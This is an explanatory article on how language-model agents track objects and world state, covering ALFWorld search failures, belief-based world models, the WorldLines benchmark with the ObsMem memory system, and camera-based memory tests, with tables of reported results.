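Written reasoning gets around this. Whatever a model writes becomes part of its input, so it can apply one swap, write down the result and start the next swap from there. The number of steps it can take then depends on how much it writes rather than on how many layers it has. In the boxes task, Tang and colleagues found that one of the signals linking an object to its box weakened steadily as more operations followed. They suggest that written steps also help by dividing a long list into stretches short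 enough for the signal to survive.

Models that reason in writing can still fail on long lists. Yen and colleagues gave such models an extra 16,000 tokens for reasoning, and many still did worse than the base models they came from. Some used up the tokens without getting far, like the Qwen 3.5 model that stopped at swap 817. Others made assumptions that oversimplified the task.

A bigger allowance would probably help, but it might not be enough. If stating a swap takes 20 tokens, a 512,000-token version of the cup game would contain about 25,600 swaps, spread over 100 tables. Only about 256 would involve the table in the question, and a model could write those out in about 5,000 tokens. But it would first have to find them all among thousands of nearly identical lines about other tables. Even at 99.9% reliability per swap, it would get all 256 right only about 77% of the time. A model that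 could keep a separate record of each table as it read, or write a few lines of code, would not have to search.

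## Searching a simulated home and not finding the object

In the tests described so far, the model receives every move in writing. An agent in a house has to search for objects itself, and most of the places it checks won't contain the one it needs. Researchers study this in simulated homes, where they hide an object, give the agent a chore that requires it, and limit the number of actions it can take.

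### How ALFWorld works

ALFWorld, from 2021, is the set of text-based household chores in which agents kept looking for a knife they had already seen. Each episode begins with a numbered list of *receptacles*, which are places that can hold objects, such as drawers, shelves and fridges. One kitchen has 25 of them: six cabinets, four stove burners, three countertops, three drawers, three shelves, a fridge, a microwave, a sink, a garbage can, a coffee machine and a toaster. The list doesn't include their contents, so the agent has to go to a countertop to see what is on it. Checking a closed cabinet takes two steps, one to reach it and one to open it.

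A typical chore is "put a clean mug in coffeemachine". Others involve heating or cooling an object, examining it under a lamp, or moving two objects of the same kind. The agent types commands such as "take mug 1 from shelf 2". It can carry only one object at a time, so moving two mugs means two trips. If a command is impossible, the game prints "Nothing happens" and the agent has wasted a step.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) limited the agent to 30 steps in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, and some studies allow more. The agent scores 1 if it completes the whole chore and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds and washes the mug but runs out of steps before reaching the coffee machine therefore gets the same score as one that only opens and closes a drawer.

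### A home delivery game from early 2025

A score of 0 doesn't show what went wrong. *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) therefore introduces a similar text game that keeps detailed logs. The agent has to deliver three objects to the right places in a small home. It can walk only between connected rooms, it gets no list of available commands, and it must type "done" when it thinks it has finished. Each model played 128 episodes of up to 50 turns. In half of them, it also had to write its plan at every turn.

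Jordan and colleagues sorted the episodes into three groups: those in which the agent delivered everything, those in which it declared itself done with something still out of place, and those aborted because it ran out of turns or broke the output formatting rules. The scores are for models from February 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Delivered everything | Declared itself done too early | Aborted |
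|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.4% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.1% | 41.4% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.1% | 41.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.6% | 54.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.7% | 31.2% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 18.0% | 53.9% |

The aborted episodes are weak evidence about tracking. For o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the usual cause was a missing angle bracket before the command. The episodes that ended too early are more informative, because the agent was wrong about the state of the world.

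When a model failed to find an object, it often had not searched far enough. All the models failed to enter some rooms and open some containers that held objects they needed. The larger models were particularly unlikely to enter another room once they had seen something similar to what they needed. In one episode, the right table was in the pantry, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never found it and left the objects on a side table, as most of the other models did.

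Models sometimes kept acting on false assumptions despite contrary evidence. They tried to use objects the game had never mentioned, and often kept trying for the whole episode. Llama 3.3 70B found the shelf where it was supposed to put a book, but then carried the book to the kitchen, left it on a counter, and gave a muddled argument that this completed the task. Models also tried to walk straight to rooms with no connecting door, most often just after picking up or delivering something. The better models stopped doing this after one failed attempt.

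In the hard episodes, the objects started inside closed containers and each had to go to a different place. When the models didn't have to write plans and could carry any number of objects, o3-mini completed 81.2% of both the easy and the hard episodes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 75.0% of both. GPT-4o completed 68.8% of the easy episodes but only 43.8% of the hard ones, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dropped from 75.0% to 12.5%. Each figure comes from only 16 episodes, so a single episode changes it by about six points. GPT-4o still got 77.1% of the objects to the right place in the hard episodes, but this partial success wouldn't show up in an all-or-nothing score like ALFWorld's.

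### What an empty drawer is worth

Suppose a mug is in a drawer with probability 0.5, on a shelf with probability 0.3, and on a counter with probability 0.2. If the agent looks in the right place, it notices the mug 80% of the time. It looks in the drawer and doesn't see the mug.

The agent may have missed the mug in the drawer, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or the mug may be on the shelf (0.30) or the counter (0.20). These three probabilities add up to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 gives the new probabilities, which are about 0.17 for the drawer, 0.50 for the shelf and 0.33 for the counter. This is the belief update of Kaelbling and colleagues, simplified because nothing moves during the search.

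| | Drawer | Shelf | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After an empty look in the drawer | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| After an empty look on the shelf as well | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| After an empty look on the counter as well | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

After the first look, the agent should try the shelf, where it has a 40% chance of finding the mug (0.50 × 0.8), compared with about 13% for a second look in the drawer. Once it has looked everywhere without success, the probabilities return to their starting values, and the drawer is again the best place to try. Going back to a place is therefore not always a sign of bad memory, though it is a mistake when better places remain.

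In the text version of ALFWorld, an agent that searches a place always sees the object if it is there. When the agent finds the drawer empty, the probability that the object is in it drops to zero, and the probabilities for the shelf and counter rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Searching the same place twice is therefore always a waste. An agent with a camera can overlook things, so it may have good reason to check again.

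The sum also suggests possible causes of a failed search. The agent may forget that it has already looked somewhere (memory). It may choose places badly because its starting probabilities are wrong or because it ignores them (search policy). Those probabilities could come from common sense or, in a robot that has watched a home for several days, from its own visual memory. The agent may also see the object but not recognize it (perception), or search sensibly and still run out of steps (step budget).

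### The egg in the garbage can

Kumar and colleagues describe an ALFWorld episode in which the task was to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, opened the fridge and found no egg. It then searched the three countertops, three shelves, six cabinets, three drawers and four stove burners. If all the cabinets and drawers were closed, the search took exactly the 30 steps the agent was allowed. It never checked the garbage can, which contained two eggs.

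The fault was mainly in the agent's search policy, and there is no sign that it forgot where it had been. The garbage can may have seemed an unlikely place to find the egg, because few people keep eggs there and the chore named it as the egg's destination. ALFWorld places objects at random among the kinds of receptacle it allows for them. For eggs, these include the garbage can but not shelves, cabinets, drawers or stove burners, so 16 of the 20 receptacles the agent checked could not have held an egg at the start. The agent had no way of knowing this, and its guesses would have been reasonable in a real kitchen. The step budget also contributed to the failure, since only five receptacles were left to check when the episode ended.

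### A record of where the egg could still be

Kumar and colleagues then gave the same agent a *belief-based world model*, a program that stores what the agent has seen and a probability for each place where the target might be. Most agents' world models predict the results of possible actions, but Kumar and colleagues argue that such predictions are a poor guide to what the agent doesn't know about the present. For example, a driver who imagines changing lanes may picture many futures in which nothing goes wrong, when it would be more useful to know that nobody has checked the blind spot.

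In ALFWorld, the program initially assigns equal probability to every receptacle where the game could have put the object. When the agent checks a receptacle and doesn't find the object, the program sets that receptacle's probability to zero and rescales the rest. The agent can use the query "where is egg" at any time without using up a step.

In the egg task, the first answer listed seven places at 14% each: the three countertops, the fridge, the garbage can, the microwave and the sink. The agent tried the fridge, the countertops and the microwave, then asked again and got 50% each for the sink and the garbage can. It tried the sink first and found the egg in the garbage can, the last of the seven places, but the search still took only nine steps. The agent finished the chore in 20 steps. It wasted six of them trying to heat the egg inside the microwave, because in ALFWorld the agent heats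 an egg while holding it. The wasted steps followed a wrong hint from WALL-E, another part of the system, which rejects impossible actions before they use up a step. The agent had also had this checker when it failed.

The wider experiment covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Sonnet 4.6, each with two common ways of prompting an agent. Besides ALFWorld, it used ScienceWorld, in which the agent does elementary science experiments in a ten-room house, and BabyAI, in which it moves around a small grid and sees only part of it at a time. In every case, the agent earned more reward and needed fewer steps with both the belief record and the checker than with neither. Kumar and colleagues report these gains as curves of reward against the share of the step budget used, rather than as a single number.

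The gains were smallest where the model already did well. Sonnet 4.6 scored close to the maximum on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld without help, so the belief record saved it only a few steps. The record helped substantially on BabyAI, where Sonnet had more room to improve. The checker added little there, probably because Sonnet seldom tried anything impossible.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the belief record helps only by reminding the agent of what it has seen. They built a memory-only version that kept the facts the agent had observed but removed the probabilities for unseen objects. This version sometimes helped the Llama and Qwen agents, but the full record consistently helped them more.

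However, the memory-only version also lacked the game's placement rules, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of tracking uncertainty from the value of being told where the game puts eggs. The placement rules can matter a great deal. In one ScienceWorld episode, an agent using Qwen3 14B had to grow an orange plant from seed. When it asked where to find a flower pot, the program returned the greenhouse with probability 1.00, before the agent had been there, and the plant grew. Without the belief record, the agent planted the seed in a bathtub and scored 39 out of 100.

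Another experiment gives better evidence that the probabilities themselves are useful. Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that objects turned up in some receptacles much more often than in others. They compared agents given probabilities with agents given the same list of possible places in random order, without numbers. Both groups completed about as many chores within the budget, but the agents with probabilities finished sooner. An accurate belief therefore helps, but Kumar and colleagues wrote each belief record by hand for a particular game, so their results don't show how an agent could learn an accurate belief in an unfamiliar house.

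### Two desks

A different agent failed because its record left something out. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to move objects around a simulated home using camera images. To keep its input short, the agent receives only the task, a short summary it wrote at the previous step, its last action, and the result of that action, including any new images, rather than a full transcript.

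In one episode, the agent had to take a dog figurine to "the desk with black handle". It found the figurine and picked it up, then alternated between desk 1 and desk 2 for eight moves in a row. It never put the figurine down or used the tool that labels the furniture in view. Mi and colleagues found that the agent's summary did not record that it had already visited and inspected both desks.

This is a memory fault. To the agent, there was always another desk to check. Its instructions included a rule against repeating the same sequence of actions, but it couldn't follow the rule reliably if its summary left out the sequence. Even a note that it had visited both desks might not have been enough, because to choose between them it also needed to record what it saw at each one, such as the color of the handles.

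Memory faults caused a minority of failures even for this agent. Mi and colleagues classified 100 episodes by hand and found 53 failures, nine of them due to lost memory. In 25, the agent confused one object or piece of furniture with another, and in 17 it left out a necessary action, such as asking the user which of several objects they meant. Short summaries can also work well. In another episode, the agent went to four cabinets in turn to find one that matched a description, without returning to any, and put a notebook in the right one.

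### When the agent has to see for itself

Loops can also occur when the record is intact. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (August 2026), Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues examined failures in VirtualHome, another simulated home, and in a version of ALFWorld that shows the agent images instead of text. They tested models that choose one action at a time, given a history of their previous actions and whether each one succeeded, and an agent of their own design that explores first and plans afterwards. Example episodes from the two kinds of agent illustrate four mechanisms that a success rate alone would not distinguish. The last column of the table is partly a matter of judgment, because logs record what an agent did but not why.

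| Mechanism | What happens | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | A small object, such as a fork, blends into the tabletop and the agent doesn't recognize it | Perception |
| Incomplete coverage | The agent inspects many plausible places, but its steps run out before it sees the object | Step budget, and search policy if it chose a poor order |
| Repeated reversal | The agent keeps undoing a change it has made and making it again | Memory of what it has already achieved |
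| View-control loop | After an action fails, the agent keeps changing its view back and forth | Search policy, because it doesn't try another approach |

Albinhassan and colleagues also counted how often Qwen3.5 agents got stuck in ALFWorld. They defined a persistent loop as at least five identical requests in a row, or six steps of alternating between two actions.

| Model | Completed the chore | Repeated a request right after it failed | Entered a persistent loop |
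|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.5% | 71.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.0% | 41.7% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.9% | 18.4% | 42.5% |

Larger models were much better at changing course after a failure, but the largest still got stuck in more than two-fifths of its episodes. In VirtualHome, Embodied-R1.5, an 8-billion-parameter model designed for robots, rarely repeated a failed request (4.6% of the time) but still entered a persistent loop in 58.0% of episodes, often by alternating between views.

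These loops look like the one between the two desks, but the cause must be at least partly different, because the models did not act on information they already had. The history in the prompt showed which actions had failed, so a longer memory would not have added that information.

Albinhassan and colleagues designed an agent that leaves less of this to the model. While the agent explores, a conventional program tracks which places it has inspected and can remove them from the agent's options. The program treats an object's location as confirmed only if several views or a successful action support it. Once the agent has located everything the chore requires, it plans using explicit rules about which actions are possible and what each one changes. With the same three Qwen3.5 models, it completed between 90.3% and 97.8% of the ALFWorld chores. On average, it failed during exploration in about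 4.5% of episodes and during planning in 1.0%.

When Qwen3.5-27B received the same information from the exploration stage but had to plan without the rules, it completed only 16.9% of chores, even with written reasoning. This was harder than ordinary play because the model had to produce the whole plan at once and got no feedback. Still, a model can evidently score low on ALFWorld because it plans poorly, even when it has been told where the objects are.

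### High scores in a house where nothing moves

As of late 2026, the best results on ALFWorld are close to the maximum. Sonnet 4.6 nearly reaches it in the text version with a limit of 30 steps, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. In the camera version, Albinhassan and colleagues got their best result with a two-stage agent using Qwen3.5-9B, which completed 97.8% of 134 episodes with a limit of 55 steps. Gemini 3 Flash, choosing its actions directly from the images, completed 50.8% in one run and averaged 55.0% over three runs with more reasoning.

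These numbers depend heavily on the conditions. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limited agents to nine rounds of planning per episode, each of which could include several actions. Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 5.2% of chores in the training homes and 3.4% in new ones. The paper also excluded two-object chores, because its model still succeeded at fewer than 10% of them after initial training, even with a looser limit. Those chores arguably demand the most tracking, since the agent has to remember the second object while it delivers the first.

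Even a perfect score would leave much of world-state tracking untested. The agent that Albinhassan and colleagues built looks around once, writes a plan, and then carries it out without looking again. It can succeed more than 90% of the time because nothing in the house moves unless the agent moves it. The house's rules are regular enough that researchers have also used a language model to simulate it.

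The episodes are also short. Successful plans by the two-stage agent with Qwen3.5-27B averaged eight actions, and the longest had 30. Even a 30-step episode fills only a tiny part of a current model's context window, and an agent that forgets where it saw the mug can often search again. A mug seen on shelf 2 stays there until the agent picks it up, so the agent never has to check whether it has moved.

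## WorldLines: household objects that move over several days

*WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test published in June, covers a shared house where, unlike in ALFWorld, other people may move a mug and someone may ask days later where it went. The tested system receives a log of several days in a simulated house, then answers a question about it or plans a chore. The paper also introduces ObsMem, a memory system designed for such logs.

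### Writing several days of household life

The houses come from the *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (2023), a collection of 211 human-designed simulated homes with 18,656 objects. For each household, WorldLines specifies which objects people can move, where those objects can go and which devices people can control.

A language model then generates projects that last several days, such as reorganizing the bathroom storage or getting up early to exercise. It includes obstacles and recoveries in each project and divides each day into sessions. In some sessions the robot and a resident are together. In others the resident acts in private, or the robot works while everyone is asleep or away.

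Within a session, one model acts as a director and sets up the situation. Models playing the residents and the robot then propose events. An event is either a remark or one of eight actions: going somewhere; inspecting, picking up, placing, opening, or closing something; changing a device's settings; or handing an object to someone.

An ordinary program, the executor, checks every proposed action. It rejects impossible ones, such as picking up a mug while already holding a book or picking up an object in another room, and records the effects of the rest. The resulting state carries over to the next day, along with notes on unfinished plans and changed preferences. Because the executor keeps the state, the same mug can't appear in two places at once in the story, and the test has a dependable record of where everything is.

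Each question or task has a *cutoff*, and the tested system gets only the visible history before it. The scorers also have the true world state and a list of the events that support the answer.

WorldLines has 310 memory questions. Of these, 145 depend on several changes of state, 100 depend on one, and 65 concern matters such as times and schedules. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and reference answers, and people checked that events before the cutoff supported them. In a separate set of 21 planning tasks, the system must produce a list of actions. On average, a planning task needs 7.6 actions and depends on 3.1 remembered facts, such as whether a cabinet is open. The memory questions therefore test how well a system reads a record of changes, although the record can have gaps. The planning tasks are closer to acting in the house, but they end once the system has produced its plan.

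### How ObsMem stores what the robot learns

ObsMem keeps what a plain text note tends to leave out, namely how and when the robot learned each fact.

It begins with an *observer gate*. Every event in the log comes with a list of who observed it, and ObsMem applies this rule:

- If the robot observed the event, store it as observed. If the event is a remark by someone else, also store what the person said as reported.
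- If the robot did not observe the event, store nothing.

When Bob says the laptop is on the sofa, the robot directly observes his statement but has only his report of where the laptop is.

Every event that passes the gate goes into an append-only log, which means that ObsMem adds entries but never changes or deletes them. Requests, promises and schedules also go into a list of commitments. Facts about the world go into a state record, in the form

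f = (thing, attribute, value, source, time)

An example is (laptop, location, sofa, observed, 09:00). For each thing and attribute, ObsMem keeps the full history H and a current snapshot S:

H = all the facts f recorded so far

S = the fact in H with the latest time

The snapshot answers "Where is the laptop now?" and the history answers "Where was it before?"

ObsMem also keeps a belief record, which labels how far to trust each snapshot. Let C be the number of pieces of evidence against the current fact, I the number of later events that could have changed it, and A the number of people involved in those events. The first matching rule applies:

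- Contradicted, if C > 0
- Uncertain, if I ≥ L₁, or if I ≥ L₂ and A ≥ L₃
- Stale, if I > 0 or the source is not direct observation
- Fresh, otherwise

The paper doesn't give the values of the fixed thresholds L₁, L₂ and L₃. If they were 3, 2 and 2, an extended version of the paper's laptop example would go as follows.

| What happens | Location in the snapshot | I | A | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
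| Bob says the laptop is on the sofa | Sofa | 0 | 0 | Stale, because it is only a report |
| The robot sees the laptop on a table and leaves the room | Table | 0 | 0 | Fresh |
| From the hall, the robot sees Bob go in | Table | 1 | 1 | Stale |
| It sees Ana go in as well | Table | 2 | 2 | Uncertain |
| It returns and finds no laptop on the table | Table | 2 | 2 | Contradicted |

Bob's remark stays in the log, so ObsMem can still answer "Who said it was on the sofa?" In ObsMem, "stale" has a broader meaning than usual because it covers any fact known only from a report, even if nothing has happened since.

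The rules don't fully explain how ObsMem handles completely hidden changes. Zhang and colleagues write that ObsMem can mark the laptop's location as uncertain if Bob enters the room outside the robot's view, but the observer gate discards events that the robot doesn't observe. The count I must therefore either include information that the robot lacks or be based on hints, such as the robot seeing Bob walk toward the door.

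The passage of time also doesn't affect whether a belief counts as fresh, unlike in the framework of Kaelbling and colleagues. If Ana takes the keys out of drawer 2 and the robot doesn't notice, then I = 0, and the belief that the keys are still there stays fresh even after ten days. The robot also can't tell from the label "contradicted" where to look next, as it could from the probabilities that Kumar and colleagues used in ALFWorld.

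For each question, a language model decides which records to search. A second language model call, the *evidence selector*, chooses up to five of the results to pass to the model that writes the answer. ObsMem also combines related events into summaries, which it uses alongside the original entries.

### The coffee timer

One example from WorldLines shows why the history matters. On May 1, Bob sets his weekend coffee routine to 08:30. Late on May 3, he mistakenly sets the timer to 04:00. At 06:55 the next morning, the robot changes it to 07:00, his weekday time. The example follows only the timer setting, not whether the machine made coffee at 04:00. At the cutoff ten minutes later, the model must answer what time Bob set by mistake and what time the robot corrected it to.

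The correct answer is 04:00 and 07:00. With Mem0, a memory system that extracts important facts from text and retrieves them by similarity, the answering model said 08:30 and 07:00. Mem0 had retrieved Bob's routine and the robot's correction but not the mistake. The routine is a reasonable match for a question about Bob and the coffee timer, so similarity alone distinguishes it poorly from a setting that lasted one night. ObsMem stored the timer's successive values in order, and with it the model answered correctly.

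WorldLines measures retrieval in two ways. *Session recall* is 1 if at least one of the top five retrieved records comes from a session that contains supporting evidence. *Event recall* is the fraction of the supporting events found among those records. In this example, the supporting events are Bob's mistake and the robot's correction. Mem0 retrieves only the correction, so its session recall is 1 and its event recall is 0.5, and the answer is still wrong.

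### Finding the session but missing the event

Zhang and colleagues compared ObsMem with Mem0 and three other memory systems designed mainly for conversation. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote all the answers. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 3, and its grades agreed with those of the majority of human raters on 87.5% of a sample of 80. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Memory system | Answer score | Session recall | Event recall | Event recall, questions with several changes |
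|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObsMem | 0.713 | 0.879 | 0.537 | 0.452 |
| A-mem | 0.575 | 0.839 | 0.355 | 0.216 |
| Mem0 | 0.554 | 0.823 | 0.378 | 0.264 |
| GraphMem | 0.457 | 0.806 | 0.243 | 0.184 |
| MemoryOS | 0.312 | 0.452 | 0.085 | 0.086 |

A-mem found a relevant session for 84% of the questions but retrieved only 36% of the supporting events on average. ObsMem was only slightly better at finding a relevant session, but its advantage was much larger in finding the supporting events.

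Some of the gap between the two measures arises because one hit is enough for full session recall but not for full event recall when a question depends on several events. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even on questions about a single change of state, where one event should usually be enough, event recall was only 0.400 for A-mem and 0.425 for Mem0. A session can include many moves, device changes and remarks, so a system that finds the right session still has a lot to search.

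The same problem occurs in memory for ordinary conversations. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who ordered a remote shutter release for a camera on February 5 and received it on February 10. Asked how long the delivery took, a memory system retrieved the message about the order and others about photography, but not the one about the arrival. On 500 questions about long chat histories, A-Mem retrieved at least one message containing part of the answer 82.2% of the time, but a model judge found that its retrieved messages were enough to answer the question only 38.0% of the time. Mem0 retrieved at least one such message less often (64.8%) but had enough evidence more often (48.0%), so ranking the systems by partial hits would have wrongly placed A-Mem above Mem0.

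In WorldLines, ObsMem had its largest lead on questions that require several changes of state, where it scored 0.762 and Mem0, the next best, scored 0.598. A-mem was slightly ahead of ObsMem on questions about times and schedules (0.692 to 0.667), a difference of less than two questions. ObsMem also scored higher on questions with several changes than on questions with one (0.667), even though it found a smaller share of the supporting events when there were several changes. Perhaps some of the listed events were not necessary, or the state history contained the answer without them.

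### Which parts of ObsMem matter

Zhang and colleagues removed one part at a time and reran the test on 62 of the questions to see what each part contributes. Six of these questions depend on at least one event that the robot did not witness, such as a resident moving something in private. Each answer can earn up to three points, so the maximum score on those six is 18.

| Version of ObsMem | Answer score | Event recall | Points on the six hidden-change questions |
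|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.699 | 0.563 | 5 of 18 |
| Without retrieval of beliefs | 0.651 | 0.558 | 0 of 18 |
| Without retrieval of world state | 0.597 | 0.532 | 2 of 18 |
| Without consolidation | 0.554 | 0.419 | 3 of 18 |
| Without the evidence selector | 0.435 | 0.466 | 0 of 18 |

The belief record is the part of ObsMem meant for hidden changes, so the drop from five points to zero is in the expected direction, but it is tiny. Removing the record lowered ObsMem's total score on all 62 questions by about nine points out of 186, and five of those came from these six questions. Even the complete system did badly on them. GPT-4o's instructions allow one point for a vague answer that contradicts nothing, so six vague answers could have earned six points, one more than ObsMem did.

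Removing the evidence selector lowered ObsMem's score the most, to 0.435, compared with A-mem's 0.575 on the full set. The questions are not the same, but the two sets are probably of similar difficulty, because the complete ObsMem scored about equally well on both. ObsMem's way of storing facts therefore doesn't explain its lead by itself. A language model that picks complementary pieces of evidence might also help a plain-text memory, but Zhang and colleagues kept the other systems' own retrieval methods. However, the version without the selector used a crude replacement, passing on results in whatever order the search produced them.

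### Help that a real robot would not have

WorldLines gives ObsMem much of the information that a robot in a real house would have to work out. Each object has a fixed identifier, so two mugs never get mixed up. Each event lists its observers, and each action has a standard form that lets a program read the change of state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would need other software to extract all of this from its sensor data.

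These labels suit ObsMem better than its competitors. All five systems received the same visible history, but the other four store memory mainly as text or as links between pieces of text. ObsMem records identifiers, observers and changes of state because its designers, who also built the test, made it for this kind of log. Its lead is good evidence that structured records help when clean structure is available, but weaker evidence about whether they would help with input from a camera and a microphone.

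Another limit is that a single model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote all the answers. It belongs to Google's cheaper, faster line, although it was a strong model in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a score of 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, compared with 66.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 78.2% for GPT-5.5. A stronger model might narrow the gap between the memory systems by making better use of incomplete evidence, or widen it by benefiting more from good evidence.

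The comparison also lacks a model that reads the whole visible log. Many days of household events would fit in Gemini 3.5 Flash's million-token window, although its score on a test with eight items hidden in a long text fell from 77.3% at 128,000 tokens to 26.6% at a million. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did include whole-history prompting when they compared memory methods in *WorldMemArena*, and they found that storing more of the right facts did not guarantee better answers.

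### A rule that needs no language model

It would also help to know how well a very simple program does. Wang and Srivastava tested one in November in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026). In their simulated homes, two or three residents make 106 to 213 moves a day. The robot can look in up to three rooms to find a particular object. It learns only from what it sees there, so it misses most of the moves.

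The simple program keeps a list of the rooms where the robot has seen each object, most recent first, and searches them in that order. Wang and Srivastava compared it with four memories that use Qwen3.8-27B. Two of these contain only written summaries, which the model revises every night. The other two let the model read past sightings of the object, with or without written notes. Each method answered 2,480 questions over 31 days in ten homes.

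| Method | Object in the first room searched | Object found within three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Past sightings and notes | 85.6% | 96.6% |
| Past sightings only | 85.2% | 95.9% |
| Last-seen rule, no language model | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| Summaries only, as a list of claims | 77.0% | 86.9% |
| Summaries only, as a playbook | 76.0% | 85.3% |

The differences among the top three methods are too small to be reliable, but the simple rule beat both kinds of summary in every home. Part of its advantage came from updating its list after every room instead of once a night. With nightly updates, it did no better than the list of claims.

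Wang and Srivastava also studied what happens when an old pattern returns. One resident falls ill for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again, and some of their belongings change rooms each time. The last-seen rule's accuracy on those objects fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness, but by only 31 on the first day of the second, because the bedroom was still on its list from the first illness. When the researchers deleted the sightings from the first illness, the second drop grew to 61 points. Accuracy with the list of claims fell by 51 points and then by 48. One of its notes tracked the resident's glass to the bedroom and back, but a week after the recovery it no longer mentioned the bedroom. These figures come from three homes, with between 4 and 11 relevant questions per home on each of those days, so only their general direction is dependable.

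The results support ObsMem's decision to keep old facts instead of rewriting them. They also make it more important to compare ObsMem with a short program that only returns the most recent recorded value, which WorldLines doesn't do. ObsMem's current snapshot uses this same last-seen rule, and the program alone might answer many of the questions about where something is now. The comparison would show how much the rest of ObsMem adds. The program couldn't answer the coffee-timer question, which asks about a value that the robot had already replaced.

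### From remembering to acting

On the 21 planning tasks, ObsMem's plans scored 0.684, compared with 0.542 for A-mem and 0.526 for Mem0. The scores reflect whether a plan fits the remembered state, whether its actions are possible, whether it uses relevant memories, and whether its steps come in a sensible order. ObsMem scored highest on all four criteria, but with so few tasks, its overall lead over A-mem is equivalent to about three perfect plans. The evaluation also didn't test whether objects were actually where the plans assumed.

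In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, Wang and Li (2026) report a much larger test of how models act in a changing world. In August they ran 15 models through 588 episodes in which an agent moved objects around a tabletop or between rooms. The agent received a text description of whatever was visible and a list of its 16 most recent actions, and it had up to 100 steps. In most episodes something changed partway through. An object might end up in the wrong place, a finished part of the task might be undone, or a new obstacle might hide something the agent needed.

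GPT-5.5 did best, completing 78.4% of the tabletop episodes and 82.5% of the indoor ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was close behind indoors (80.4%) but completed only 56.6% on the tabletop. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of the smaller open models, completed about 9% of each.

Averaged over all 15 models, moving an object to the wrong place barely changed the success rate, which rose by 0.9 percentage points on the tabletop and fell by 1.0 indoors. Hiding something behind a new obstacle lowered it more, by 10.4 points on the tabletop and 4.4 indoors. Several models almost never succeeded even when nothing changed, which pulls the average changes toward zero, so the effect on a capable model could be larger. An agent also doesn't need to remember where a misplaced object was if it can see the object now, but it has to search for one it can't see.

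## Finding and moving objects from camera images

WorldLines labels every object and lists who saw each event, but a robot with a camera has to work this out from images. Suppose it drives past a dresser with a phone on it, and an hour later someone asks for the phone. The robot may fail because it never recognized the phone, because it forgot where the phone was, or because it can't get there or pick the phone up. These failures look the same in a success rate, but they need different remedies, and a better memory would help only with the second.

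### Objects seen in passing and objects that moved

*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) focuses on memory, with 2,554 episodes in simulated homes. Each episode starts with a recorded history, usually about 80 steps long, of a robot doing various chores. The model then gets a new task and at most eight actions to complete it. The evidence it needs typically appeared more than 50 steps before the end of the history.

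In the *passive observation* episodes, the robot has to find an object that it saw while doing something else. On average, 11 objects were visible when it saw the object, and nothing in the history marked that one as important. In the *dynamic tracking* episodes, the history shows an object before and after its location or state changed, and the robot has to act on the latest location or state. For example, a book goes from a bed to a box and then to a desk. These changes are all in the record, unlike Ana's moves in the keys example, so a robot that goes back to the bed has made an avoidable mistake.

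There are two smaller families. *Interaction failure* episodes test whether the robot remembers what a failed action revealed, for example, that the top drawer is locked. In *experience generalization* episodes, the history includes several corrections, such as moving a knife and a spoon to a drawer, and the robot must then put a fork in the right place.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by some of the 16 vision-language models tested (models that take images as well as text).

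| Model | Seen in passing | Moved or changed | Failed interaction | Generalization | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 53.9 | 60.5 | 75.4 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 72.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 61.0 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 68.0 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.1 | 20.3 | 45.3 | 63.1 | 43.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 58.5 | 25.7 | 11.8 | 67.5 | 40.9 |
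| GPT-5.4 mini | 55.1 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 41.4 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4 | 26.6 | 11.8 | 21.7 | 25.4 |

The five best models all did worst on objects that had moved or changed. In these episodes, Qwen3-VL-32B first went to an outdated or otherwise wrong place 70.6% of the time, compared with 34.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one episode, a credit card moved from the coffee table to the side table, and GPT-5.4 mini kept returning to the coffee table until it gave up.

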